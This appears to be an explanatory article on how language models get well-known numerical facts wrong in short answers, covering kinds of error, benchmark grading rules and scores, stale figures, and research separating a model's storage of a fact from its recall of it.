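# How language models get well-known numerical facts wrong in short reference answers

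## What counts as a wrong figure in a short answer?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people now use them the way they once used an encyclopedia. When someone asks how far away the Moon is, or how wide Jupiter's moon Ganymede is, the chatbot gives a definite figure in a sentence or two, usually without a source. A short reference answer is a reply like this, which states a fact in one to three sentences as an encyclopedia would.

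Some of the figures in these answers are wrong, and the wording rarely shows which ones. To count, explain or catch these errors, we first have to decide what makes a figure wrong. This takes care, because a phrase like "the distance to the Moon" can refer to several numbers.

### How a model arrives at a figure

A developer trains a model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. The training program gives the model part of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that did come next slightly more probable. It repeats this across trillions of pieces of text. Thousands of web pages continue "the average distance to the Moon is" with 384,400 km or 238,855 miles, so the trained model does too.

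Language models write text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a word or part of a word, and in a number it is often one to three digits. A model may therefore write 384,400 as "384", a comma and "400", choosing each in turn.

A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from its weights alone, without search or other tools. The weights contain no table of planetary data that the model could look up or an engineer could correct. The model generates a figure the same way it generates the words around it, and can produce a wrong digit as fluently as a right one.

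Many chatbots also use retrieval, thinking, or both. In retrieval, the software around the model looks up documents or data and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can copy the figure from a page. Thinking is text that the model writes before its final answer. For example, a model asked for Ganymede's diameter might first write down the radius and then double it. Both steps can help, but a retrieved page may be out of date, and a model can double the wrong number.

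### Which distance?

To call a figure wrong, one needs something to hold it against. A reference value is the figure in an authoritative table, taken together with its definition, its unit, its date and its uncertainty. The usual measure of a miss is the relative error:

relative error = (stated value − reference value) / reference value

Graders accept any answer within some range of the reference value, called the tolerance. This rule is objective once someone has chosen the reference value.

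For the Moon's distance, the choice of figure is fairly easy. NASA Space Place's *How Far Away Is the Moon?* gives the average as 238,855 miles, or 384,400 km. Because the orbit is not a circle, the distance varies from 225,623 miles (about 363,100 km) at the nearest point to 252,088 miles (about 405,700 km) at the farthest. These are typical values, since the Moon's orbit changes over the year and the extremes are roughly 357,000 and 407,000 km. All these distances are from the centre of the Earth to the centre of the Moon. Someone standing on the equator with the Moon overhead is one Earth radius closer, or about 378,000 km away on average.

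A model asked how far away the Moon is answers well if it says "384,400 km" without further explanation, because nearly everyone who asks means the average distance between the centres of the Earth and the Moon. "405,700 km" is a bad answer to the same question, even though the Moon is about that far away near the farthest point of its orbit.

People get these numbers wrong too, and models learn from what people write. Universe Today's *What is the Distance to the Moon?* gives the farthest point as 406,696 km, but its figure in miles matches NASA's and converts to 405,696 km, so somebody seems to have mistyped one digit. The relative error is a quarter of a percent, and a plausibility check would not catch it either, because the Moon is sometimes that far away.

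Mars is much harder because its distance from Earth ranges from 55.7 to 401.3 million km, a ratio of 7.2, according to the archived copy of NASA's *Mars Fact Sheet*. "How far away is Mars?" has no good one-number answer without a date or the word "average". Space.com's guide *Distance to Mars* gives an average of 225 million km, which is 44 percent too low when Mars is at its farthest and about four times the actual distance at its closest approach.

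"Closest" also has more than one meaning. Space.com gives a theoretical minimum of 54.6 million km and a closest recorded approach of 56 million km, in 2003. The fact sheet's figure of 55.7 million km falls between the two.

Calling a distance between Earth and Mars "average" doesn't settle whether it is correct either. The popular figure of 225 million km is close to 228.5 million, the midpoint between the nearest and farthest distances, but the average over time is higher. Suppose both orbits are circles around the Sun, with radii of 149.6 and 228 million km. Halfway round from closest to farthest, the lines from the Sun to the two planets form a right angle, and the planets are √(149.6² + 228²) ≈ 273 million km apart. Averaging over all angles gives about 253 million km. So a model that answers "225 million km on average" is repeating the accepted figure, which is about 11 percent below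 the literal average.

Mars is on average 228 million km from the Sun, which is within 2 percent of the popular figure for its distance from Earth. A model asked for the distance from Earth could give the distance from the Sun by mistake, and a grader who looked only at the number would mark it correct.

The astronomical unit, used for distances in the solar system, shows how the same digits can be exact in one sentence and false in another. It approximates the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Until 2012 astronomers defined it indirectly by fixing a number called the Gaussian gravitational constant, so they had to measure the unit's length in metres. They got 149,597,870,700 m, give or take 3 m. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B2* (2012) then defined the unit as exactly 149,597,870,700 m and dropped the Gaussian constant. Astronomers now measure the Sun's mass parameter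 instead, which is its mass multiplied by the constant of gravitation.

When the astronomical unit was redefined, its digits stayed the same but the 3 m uncertainty was removed, so "One astronomical unit is 149,597,870.7 km" is exactly true. "The Sun is 149,597,870.7 km away" is a poor answer, because the real distance varies between 147.1 and 152.1 million km over a year, according to NASA.

### Ganymede to the nearest few kilometres

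Even the width of a solid moon depends on a definition and has a margin of error. *Planetary Satellite Physical Parameters*, a table from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists Ganymede's mean radius as 2,631.2 ± 1.7 km. The table defines mean radius as the radius of a sphere with the same volume as the moon. Doubling the radius and its uncertainty gives a diameter of 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km.

Other respectable pages give slightly different figures. A NASA table comparing large moons gives 5,262 km, while NASA's public page on Ganymede rounds to 5,260. *What is the largest moon in the Solar System?*, on Caltech's educational site Cool Cosmos, gives 5,268 km, as does the Planetary Science Institute's *Ganymede Information Page*, written for NASA's planetary data archive.

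The figures 5,262 km and 5,268 km differ by about a tenth of a percent, which is less than two of JPL's standard deviations. A model that answers 5,268 km has given a published value, and a grader who accepted only 5,262 km would wrongly mark it as an error.

Readers can also use the uncertainty to judge how many digits to trust. JPL lists Ganymede's radius as 2631.20 km with an uncertainty of 1.70 km, so the decimals carry almost no information. For Saturn's moon Titan, the uncertainty is 0.02 km, so the decimals are meaningful. Neptune's moon Nereid has a radius of 170 km, plus or minus 25, so even the second digit is uncertain. A model that gives all three diameters to the nearest hundred metres is right to do so only for Titan. For the other two, the extra digits are invented precision, because neither the source nor the model's own knowledge supports them.

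### Mixed definitions

Jupiter has no solid surface. Galanti and Kaspi (2026) explain in *The shape of Jupiter is redefined by radio-occultation data* that astronomers usually place its edge where the atmospheric pressure is 1 bar, about the air pressure at the Earth's surface. The planet also bulges at the equator. *Numbers about the solar system II*, from the French institute for celestial mechanics (IMCCE), lists an equatorial radius of 71,492 km for Jupiter, a polar radius of 66,854 km and a mean radius of 69,911 km. The Earth's equatorial and mean radii are 6,378.14 km and 6,371.00 km. Using the equatorial radius instead of the mean raises the figure for the Earth by 0.1 percent and the figure for Jupiter by more than 2 percent.

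Tables made by people mix equatorial and mean radii, or at least leave them unlabelled. In *Large Language Models Achieve Gold Medal Performance at the International Olympiad*, Pinheiro, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested five models on exams from the International Olympiad on Astronomy and Astrophysics. They gave each model the sheet of constants that human contestants receive. The sheet lists "Radius of Earth" as 6.378 × 10⁶ m and "Radius of Jupiter" as 6.991 × 10⁷ m, without defining either. Judging by the French table, the first looks like an equatorial radius and the second like a mean one.

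Mixing mean and equatorial radii makes little difference here. The page's figures make Jupiter 10.96 times as wide as the Earth, compared with 10.97 using mean radii for both and 11.21 using equatorial radii for both. But a model trained on pages like this one learns two different numbers for "the radius of Jupiter", often with nothing nearby to distinguish them.

Models can give a correct number for a neighbouring quantity even when both quantities are labelled. One problem in the 2025 exam required choosing between the tropical year, which follows the seasons, and the sidereal year, which measures the Earth's orbit against the stars. They differ by about 20 minutes. Both were labelled on the sheet, but none of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly. A long exam problem is a different task from a short reference answer, but the error is the same.

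The same thing may explain a widely shared complaint about GPT-5. In September 2025 Futurism reported that a Reddit user had asked the model for the gross domestic product (GDP) of various countries and got figures "literally double the actual values". For Poland the model gave more than $2 trillion, while the International Monetary Fund's figure was about $979 billion. Futurism guessed that the model had absorbed boasts by Poland's president about an economy of over $1 trillion. Those boasts might explain an answer of $1 trillion, but they don't explain one of $2 trillion.

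A switch of definitions would better explain GPT-5's figure for Poland. Nominal GDP is converted into dollars at market exchange rates. GDP at purchasing-power parity uses rates that adjust for price differences, so a country where rent and haircuts are cheap gets a larger total. Polish prices are low enough to make this total roughly double the nominal one, which is close to GPT-5's answer. This explanation is a conjecture from the size of the number. Futurism didn't compare the answer with purchasing-power data, and a model could produce a doubled figure in other ways.

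It seems fair to read an unlabelled figure as an ordinary reader would, and to count it as wrong if it is inaccurate on that reading. Someone who asks for Poland's GDP in dollars and is told "over $2 trillion" will compare it with other countries' nominal figures and conclude that Poland is twice as rich as it is. So the answer was wrong even if the conjecture is right. Adding "at purchasing-power parity" would have corrected it, whereas a figure the model had made up would need replacing.

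### Figures that were once right

A stale figure is a value that was once correct and has since been revised. The number of Saturn's moons is a good example because it changes often and by large amounts. In 2019 astronomers found 20 new moons, which brought the total to 82 and put Saturn ahead of Jupiter (Science News, *With 20 new moons, Saturn now has the most*). By early 2025 the count was 146. That March the IAU recognised 128 more, for a total of 274 (UBC News, *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons*, 2025). On March 16, 2026, the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house for such discoveries, announced another 11, which brought the total to 285 (EarthSky, *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here*, 2026). The total was still 285 on August 7, 2026 (Space Daily, *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons*, 2026).

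Asked how many moons Saturn has, a model whose training text ends in 2024 will answer 146 if it remembers well. It has recalled its training text correctly, but the figure it gives the reader is too low by almost half. Retrieval can fix this only if the page it finds is current. NASA's *Saturn Moons* still listed 274 in a copy from July 2026, four months after the count had changed, so a model that looked the number up on the most official page available would have copied an outdated figure.

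Giving the date helps because a statement such as "Saturn had 274 confirmed moons as of March 2025" will stay true even if more are discovered.

Most revisions are far smaller. NASA (2026) announced in February 2026 that data from 13 flybys by its Juno spacecraft had reduced the estimate of Jupiter's equatorial radius from 71,492 to 71,488 km. The old value is now technically out of date everywhere it appears, including in most of the text current models learned from. But the change is 0.006 percent, within the 4 km margin that the French table already gave for the old figure. Marking a short answer wrong for using the old figure would be pedantic, unless the question was about the new measurement.

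### Kinds of error

The size of an error often hints at its cause. A figure that is exactly half the reference value suggests that the model gave a radius instead of a diameter. A factor of 1.61, or its inverse 0.62, suggests that it confused miles and kilometres, and a factor of exactly ten or a thousand suggests a misplaced decimal point or "million" written for "billion". Pinheiro and colleagues found that models often misjudge astronomical distances by whole orders of magnitude. These patterns are only clues. In the Polish case, for example, the factor of two has nothing to do with radii.

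An answer with invented precision can have a relative error close to zero, because the extra digits can fall well within the uncertainty of the reference value. A grader who computes only the relative error will pass such an answer. The wrong answers in the table are illustrations, not quotations from a model.

| Kind of error | A wrong answer | Reference value | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
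| Wrong value | "Ganymede is 5,622 km across" (two digits swapped) | 5,262 km | +7% |
| Wrong attribute | "Ganymede is 2,631 km across" (the radius) | 5,262 km | −50% |
| Wrong definition | "Jupiter's equatorial radius is 69,911 km" (the mean radius) | 71,488 km | −2% |
| Unit slip: a wrong conversion, or a figure with the wrong unit | "The Moon is 238,855 km away" (the figure in miles) | 384,400 km | −38% |
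| Power-of-ten error | "Mars comes within 5.57 million km of Earth" | 55.7 million km | −90% |
| Stale figure | "Saturn has 146 known moons" | 285, as of August 2026 | −49% |
| Invented precision | "Ganymede is 5,262.417 km across" | 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km | almost 0 |

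## How often do language models get such figures wrong?

Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models of 2026, gets more than a fifth of the questions wrong on one hard test of factual memory. Those questions are much more obscure than "How far away is the Moon?", so the error rate for famous figures is almost certainly lower. It is hard to say how much lower, because test builders tend to leave out questions that models answer easily. The rate also depends on how the tester marks nearly correct numbers.

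### How a grader marks a number

In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one reference answer each. It quickly became a standard benchmark for comparing how well models answer questions without looking anything up. Marking thousands of replies by hand is slow, so a language model reads each question, reference answer and reply, and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

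SimpleQA marked a numerical answer correct only if it matched the reference answer to its last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer was 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, and the grader marked it wrong for a difference of 46 visitors.

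That mark is defensible, since the question was about the exact number and the model's answer was worded as exact. For the Moon, though, the rule is ambiguous, because the two zeros at the end of "384,400 km" could be measured digits or the result of rounding. An answer of 384,403 km is wrong if the zeros are significant and right otherwise.

Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions and corrected many of the reference answers. They also dropped the rule about the last significant figure. Instead, they wrote an accepted range into the numeric reference answers, with a width that depends on the kind of number:

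- Counts up to 50 must match exactly, and so must quantities that are exact by nature, such as mathematical constants.
- Quantities from 51 to 10,000 generally get a margin of about 1 percent.
- Quantities above 10,000 generally get a margin of about 5 percent.

Of the about 200 numeric answers they sorted this way, 89 needed an exact match, 84 were allowed the 1 percent margin and 12 were allowed the 5 percent margin. The other 16 were not really quantities, or contained errors.

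With the new ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions, before the set was reduced to 1,000. The gain is about 20 questions. If the ranges account for all of it, roughly one numeric answer in ten went from wrong to right because the marking changed. The castle answer now counts as correct too, because any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 is accepted.

Applied to the Moon and some other bodies, the ranges catch most of the gross errors and let the subtle ones through:

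| Quantity | Reference value | Accepted range | A flawed answer that passes | A wrong answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon's average distance | 384,400 km | 365,180 to 403,620 km | 384,403 km (invented last digit) | 238,855 km (the figure in miles) |
| Moon's diameter | 3,475 km | 3,440 to 3,510 km | 3,475.218 km (invented decimals) | 1,737 km (the radius) |
| Ganymede's diameter | 5,262 km | 5,209 to 5,315 km | 5,262.417 km (invented decimals) | 5,622 km (two digits swapped) |
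| Jupiter's equatorial radius | 71,488 km | 67,914 to 75,062 km | 69,911 km (the mean radius) | 142,976 km (the diameter) |
| Saturn's known moons | 285 | 283 to 287 | 284 (miscounted by one) | 274 (stale) |

This grader accepts "384,403 km" even if the model made up the final 3, because the answer is 3 km from the reference value and the range allows a difference of up to 19,220 km. The range is still narrow enough to reject the Moon's typical nearest and farthest distances.

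Taken literally, the margins depend on the unit, so Ganymede's diameter would get a margin of 1 percent in kilometres and 5 percent in metres. Haas and colleagues avoid some of these problems by setting a range for each question. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, they accept 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees. A 1 percent margin would have accepted longitudes up to about 36 km east or west of the correct one.

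They also removed numeric questions on which the sources disagreed by more than 5 percent. This makes the marking fairer, but it excludes some of the figures most likely to confuse a reader. For example, they would remove a question about the average distance from Earth to Mars if one source gave the popular figure and another gave the literal average.

The grading instructions treat vague answers oddly. In their example, a paper has 120,000 citations and the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. A reply of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer. By the same logic, "The Moon is 350,000 km away" is incorrect and "The Moon is around 350,000 km away" is not attempted, although most readers would take the same wrong number from both. "I think it's 350,000 km" is also incorrect, because hedging doesn't excuse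 a reply that commits to a wrong answer.

### Scores on hard questions

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified combine the marks into a number called the F1 score. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. With N questions, a attempts and c correct answers, the formula simplifies:

F1 = 2 × (c/N) × (c/a) / (c/N + c/a) = 2c / (N + a)

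An abstention reduces a, so it lowers the score less than a wrong answer does, though a guess with a fair chance of success still raises the score. These are some of the 2025 results from Haas and colleagues, in percent. The "wrong" column is the share attempted minus the share correct.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct when attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
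| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 54.1 | 28.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score is almost twice that of Claude Opus 4. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 percent of the questions and was right on 54.1 percent of those, nearly the same share as Gemini. Across all 1,000 questions, Gemini gave about 436 wrong answers and Claude about 163, but Gemini also gave 361 more correct ones. Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong figure does compared with no figure.

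The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same questions itself but reports the share of correct answers instead of F1 because, according to its *SimpleQA Verified*, that share is easier to interpret. On that measure, o3 moves ahead of GPT-5, which abstained more often.

Haas and colleagues give one set of scores per model and don't separate numbers from names and dates, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 55.6 doesn't show how often the model got a number wrong.

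A newer Google test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.2 percent, GPT-5 55.8 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6 percent. Claude's other 69.4 percent probably includes abstentions as well as wrong answers, since this measure gives no credit for abstaining and earlier Claude models abstained a lot.

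Google built both of these tests and its models lead on both, which could suggest bias. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also came first when Haas and colleagues ran OpenAI's original SimpleQA.

For models from late 2026, the most useful scores come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed it to penalise wrong guesses, as they explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and an abstention does neither:

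index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / questions

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a score of zero means a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored barely above zero. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it was one of four models out of 40 with a positive score.

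Models improved quickly in 2026 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier version with a score of 33, and GPT-6 Astra led a later one with 44. In the newest version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The highest accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers, rose from 57 to 68 percent over the same three versions.

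Subtracting a model's index from its accuracy gives its share of wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 percent and an index of 20, so it answered about 37 percent of the questions wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68 percent and an index of 46, so it answered about 22 percent wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most about 66 percent right. Its index was 54, so it answered at most about 12 percent wrongly. It ranked above Claude Fable 5.1 on the index because it made fewer errors, even though it got fewer questions right.

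Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it can't give the right one, so a model that answers few questions correctly can still have a very low rate. In one version of the leaderboard, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

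Companies also use "hallucination rate" for other measurements. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its blog post first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent. Later that day OpenAI changed it to 2 percent and lowered the rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2 to 9.4 percent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available model's performance. The 2 percent is not comparable to the rates from Artificial Analysis, nor is it the chance that Astra gets the Moon's distance wrong. The drop from Sol to Astra is more informative, and it is large in both the original and the revised figures.

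### Why these rates don't apply to the Moon

Suppose a model answers 9,900 of 10,000 ordinary questions correctly. A tester who keeps only the 100 it missed will report an accuracy of zero. Real tests filter questions in a similar but milder way, usually with several models.

Haas and colleagues often had to choose among questions that shared a source or resembled each other. When they could, they kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Finally, they removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, which alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 58.4 to 55.6.

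The scores also seem to depend partly on which models' failures the testers used to filter the questions. GPT-4o was in the filter, and it scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another model in the filter, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained half a point, and o4-mini gained 2.9.

The questions in FACTS Parametric are closer to what people ask, because Cheng and colleagues started from topics that many users had shown interest in. But they chose the least frequent of those topics and kept the questions that were difficult for a group of open models.

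The resulting questions are very unlike "How wide is Ganymede?". One numeric question in SimpleQA Verified asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season. Few web pages would mention the answer, 25, while thousands give the Moon's distance. Models recall popular facts much more reliably than rare ones.

Indirect evidence suggests that models do well on easier questions. Haas and colleagues describe older collections such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high on them for the results to be useful in comparing models. This is encouraging for questions about the Moon, but it doesn't give us an error rate for planetary figures.

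Measuring a low error rate also takes a lot of questions. The 76.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro has a margin of 1.8 points either way, which is small enough to separate it from its rivals. On a test of the same size made up of famous figures, a model with a 0.5 percent error rate would make about ten mistakes and one with a 0.3 percent rate about six. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a company that wants to show progress has little reason to build such a test.

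Astronomy has its own question sets, but they measure other things. *AstroMLab 1* (Ting, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 4,425 multiple-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions, five about each of 885 review articles. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 85.0 percent right.

A typical question asks why bright quasars become rarer at great distances. Answering it correctly shows some understanding of research astronomy but is weak evidence that a model remembers the width of a moon. The questions are also multiple choice, so a model can rule out absurd options, and blind guessing among the four earns 25 percent. A model that writes "Ganymede is 5,622 km across" has no list to choose from. Some of the reference answers are probably wrong too. The articles go back to 1963, and Ting and colleagues warn that questions from the older ones may contain outdated information,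 so they treat their accuracy figures as lower limits.

The olympiad exams that Pinheiro and colleagues used don't test whether models remember constants, because the models could read them off a sheet. We can't learn from either study how often a model misstates the Moon's distance.

A tester could easily measure the error rate by asking for each moon radius in JPL's table in several wordings and units, and repeating every question many times. JPL's uncertainties would be a better tolerance for judging answers than a flat 1 or 5 percent. The tester could count invented digits separately from wrong values. The tester should also report famous and obscure moons separately, since an average over both would mostly reflect how many obscure moons were on the list.

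### Errors in deployed chatbots

The benchmark scores above are for models answering from memory. SimpleQA Verified becomes almost trivial when the model can search. Many people use chatbots that search, so they may see different kinds of errors.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the answers by hand on five criteria: factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

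The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, but they sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. This is the same kind of error as giving Saturn 146 moons, with worse consequences, because someone who gets an old figure for a benefit may make a bad decision about money.

Full Fact also found that several chatbots gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations, so a reader in Scotland can get an answer that is correct only elsewhere, such as in England. Giving Jupiter's mean radius as its equatorial radius is a similar error.

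Asking the same question every day shows whether a chatbot's answer is stable. A chatbot that is right on six days out of seven might pass a test that asks each question once, but it would still mislead a seventh of the people who ask, and they would have no reason to ask again.

The design is less suited to estimating an overall error rate. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, but covers only 22 questions. If one of them concerns a figure that changed recently, a chatbot could get it wrong 70 times and appear to have an error rate of nearly 5 percent. The questions also lean towards British public affairs, where budgets and new laws keep changing the numbers. A model's old training text does much less harm when the figure is stable, such as the width of Ganymede.

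Sometimes the wrong figure comes from the user. The British consumer group Which? asked chatbots about investing a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, the amount a person can put into tax-free savings accounts each year. The limit was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the error. The closed-book tests above would not detect this failure, because a model could give the correct limit when asked for it and still not correct a user who gets it wrong.

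Even a very low error rate would affect many people. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's search results. If each user looked up one well-known figure a month and one answer in a thousand was wrong, AI Overviews would give 2.5 million wrong figures every month.

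## Why does a model miss a figure that was in its training text?

Ganymede's diameter appears in encyclopedias, school books and news stories, so the right figure was almost certainly in a large model's training text. If the model still answers "5,622 km", either it never stored the right figure in its weights, or it stored the figure but failed to retrieve it when asked. Researchers call storing a fact "encoding" and retrieving it "recall".

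A model may miss a figure because it never stored it or because it failed to recall it, and the reader sees the same wrong number in both cases. If the model never stored the figure, the developer has to train a bigger model or find more text about it. But the model may produce a figure it has stored after some thinking or with a fuller prompt.

### Separating storage from recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiProfile, a test meant to tell the two failures apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and wrote ten questions about each.

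Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. In one, the model gets the original Wikipedia text up to the word before the answer and has to continue it. In the other, it gets the same text followed by a question. The model probably read this text in training, so the text should be the prompt most likely to produce the answer.

Four questions test recall without showing the model the Wikipedia text. Two ask for the fact in the same direction as the article, and two reverse it. One reversed question asks which district in Pakistan's Lahore Division covers 3,995 square kilometres. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

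Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced more than 4 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also one of the thirteen, graded them all. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers as well, the two agreed on 98.2 percent. The score for a question q is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

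Calderon and colleagues then apply two rules:

- A model encodes a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions, without thinking.
- A model knows a fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions.

These are the results for five of the models, in percent of all facts. The last three columns add up to the first, apart from rounding.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
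|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25 to 33 percent. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 hasn't encoded 85 percent of the facts, and it has encoded but never recalls another 13 percent. In the 27-billion-parameter version, those shares are 23 and 32 percent.

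Rare facts are the hardest to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Among the leading models, this gap often exceeds 25 points.

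It is unclear how much of this applies to numbers. Numeric values are one of 19 answer types in WikiProfile, and Calderon and colleagues don't give separate scores for them. They do report that reversed questions remained harder when they analyzed each answer type separately. They also left out facts that change over time, so the test doesn't cover stale figures.

The recall rule is also stricter than a reader would be. It covers forward questions, such as how wide Ganymede is, and reversed ones, such as which moon is 5,262 km wide. Hardly anyone asks the reversed kind. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, and both reversed questions for 74 percent. Its recall therefore failed on ordinary reference questions for about one encoded fact in six, compared with one in three under the full rule.

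### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts they have encoded but can't recall directly, and at most 20 percent of those they haven't encoded. The gain is largest for rare facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking added 20 points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones.

Thinking helps models recall these figures, which is surprising because there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that the Gemini and GPT-5 models gave the right answer more consistently with thinking than without it. This counts against the explanation that thinking only makes the answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. More varied answers would have been less consistent. The models are also unlikely to have deduced the answers from other facts, because each figure is a single fact that needs no chain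 of deductions. The most likely explanation is that the extra text helps the model recall the stored answer. A model that first writes a few lines about Jupiter's largest moon has produced text more like the training pages that contained the figure.

The benefit of thinking before answering may depend on how the developer trained the model. The Gemma 3 models, which were only told to think step by step, became less consistent. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to write down everything they knew about thousands of subjects, and also found that the effect of more reasoning effort on the quality of the facts varied by model.

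### Does the test measure storage?

The rule for encoding a fact is easier to meet than the rule for knowing it, since a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one question out of two but counts as knowing it only if it passes four out of four. Suppose a model has an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question, and the Wikipedia text makes no difference. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts and know 0.9⁴ ≈ 66 percent. These figures are similar to GPT-5's, although the example has no difference between storage and recall.

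Real answers aren't independent, because a model that misses one question about a fact is likely to miss the next. The rules therefore probably explain only part of the gap, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to stored knowledge that the model can't retrieve. A fairer comparison would ask the same question with and without its Wikipedia paragraph.

The multiple-choice results are better evidence because the same rule applies to both directions there. Nearly all the models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer. But reversed questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the answer from four options, and were easier for nine of the thirteen models. A model that can pick the right answer has presumably stored something about the fact.

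The surrounding text may also give the answer away. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), which followed models through their training on Wikipedia, warns that a model can make an educated guess from related facts, and that it may answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later. Calderon and colleagues told the model that chose the facts to reject guessable ones. Exact figures are fairly safe, because a model is very unlikely to guess 5,262 by luck. But if the paragraph has already given Ganymede's radius, the model can double it to get the diameter.

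The test could also miss facts that a model has stored from a different page with different wording. This seems rare, since only 0.8 percent of the facts were ones that GPT-5 knew with thinking despite failing both encoding questions.

Passing the encoding test means that at least one prompt gets the model to produce the figure, so a model that missed it could have answered correctly with a different prompt. The test doesn't show where in the weights the figure is stored.

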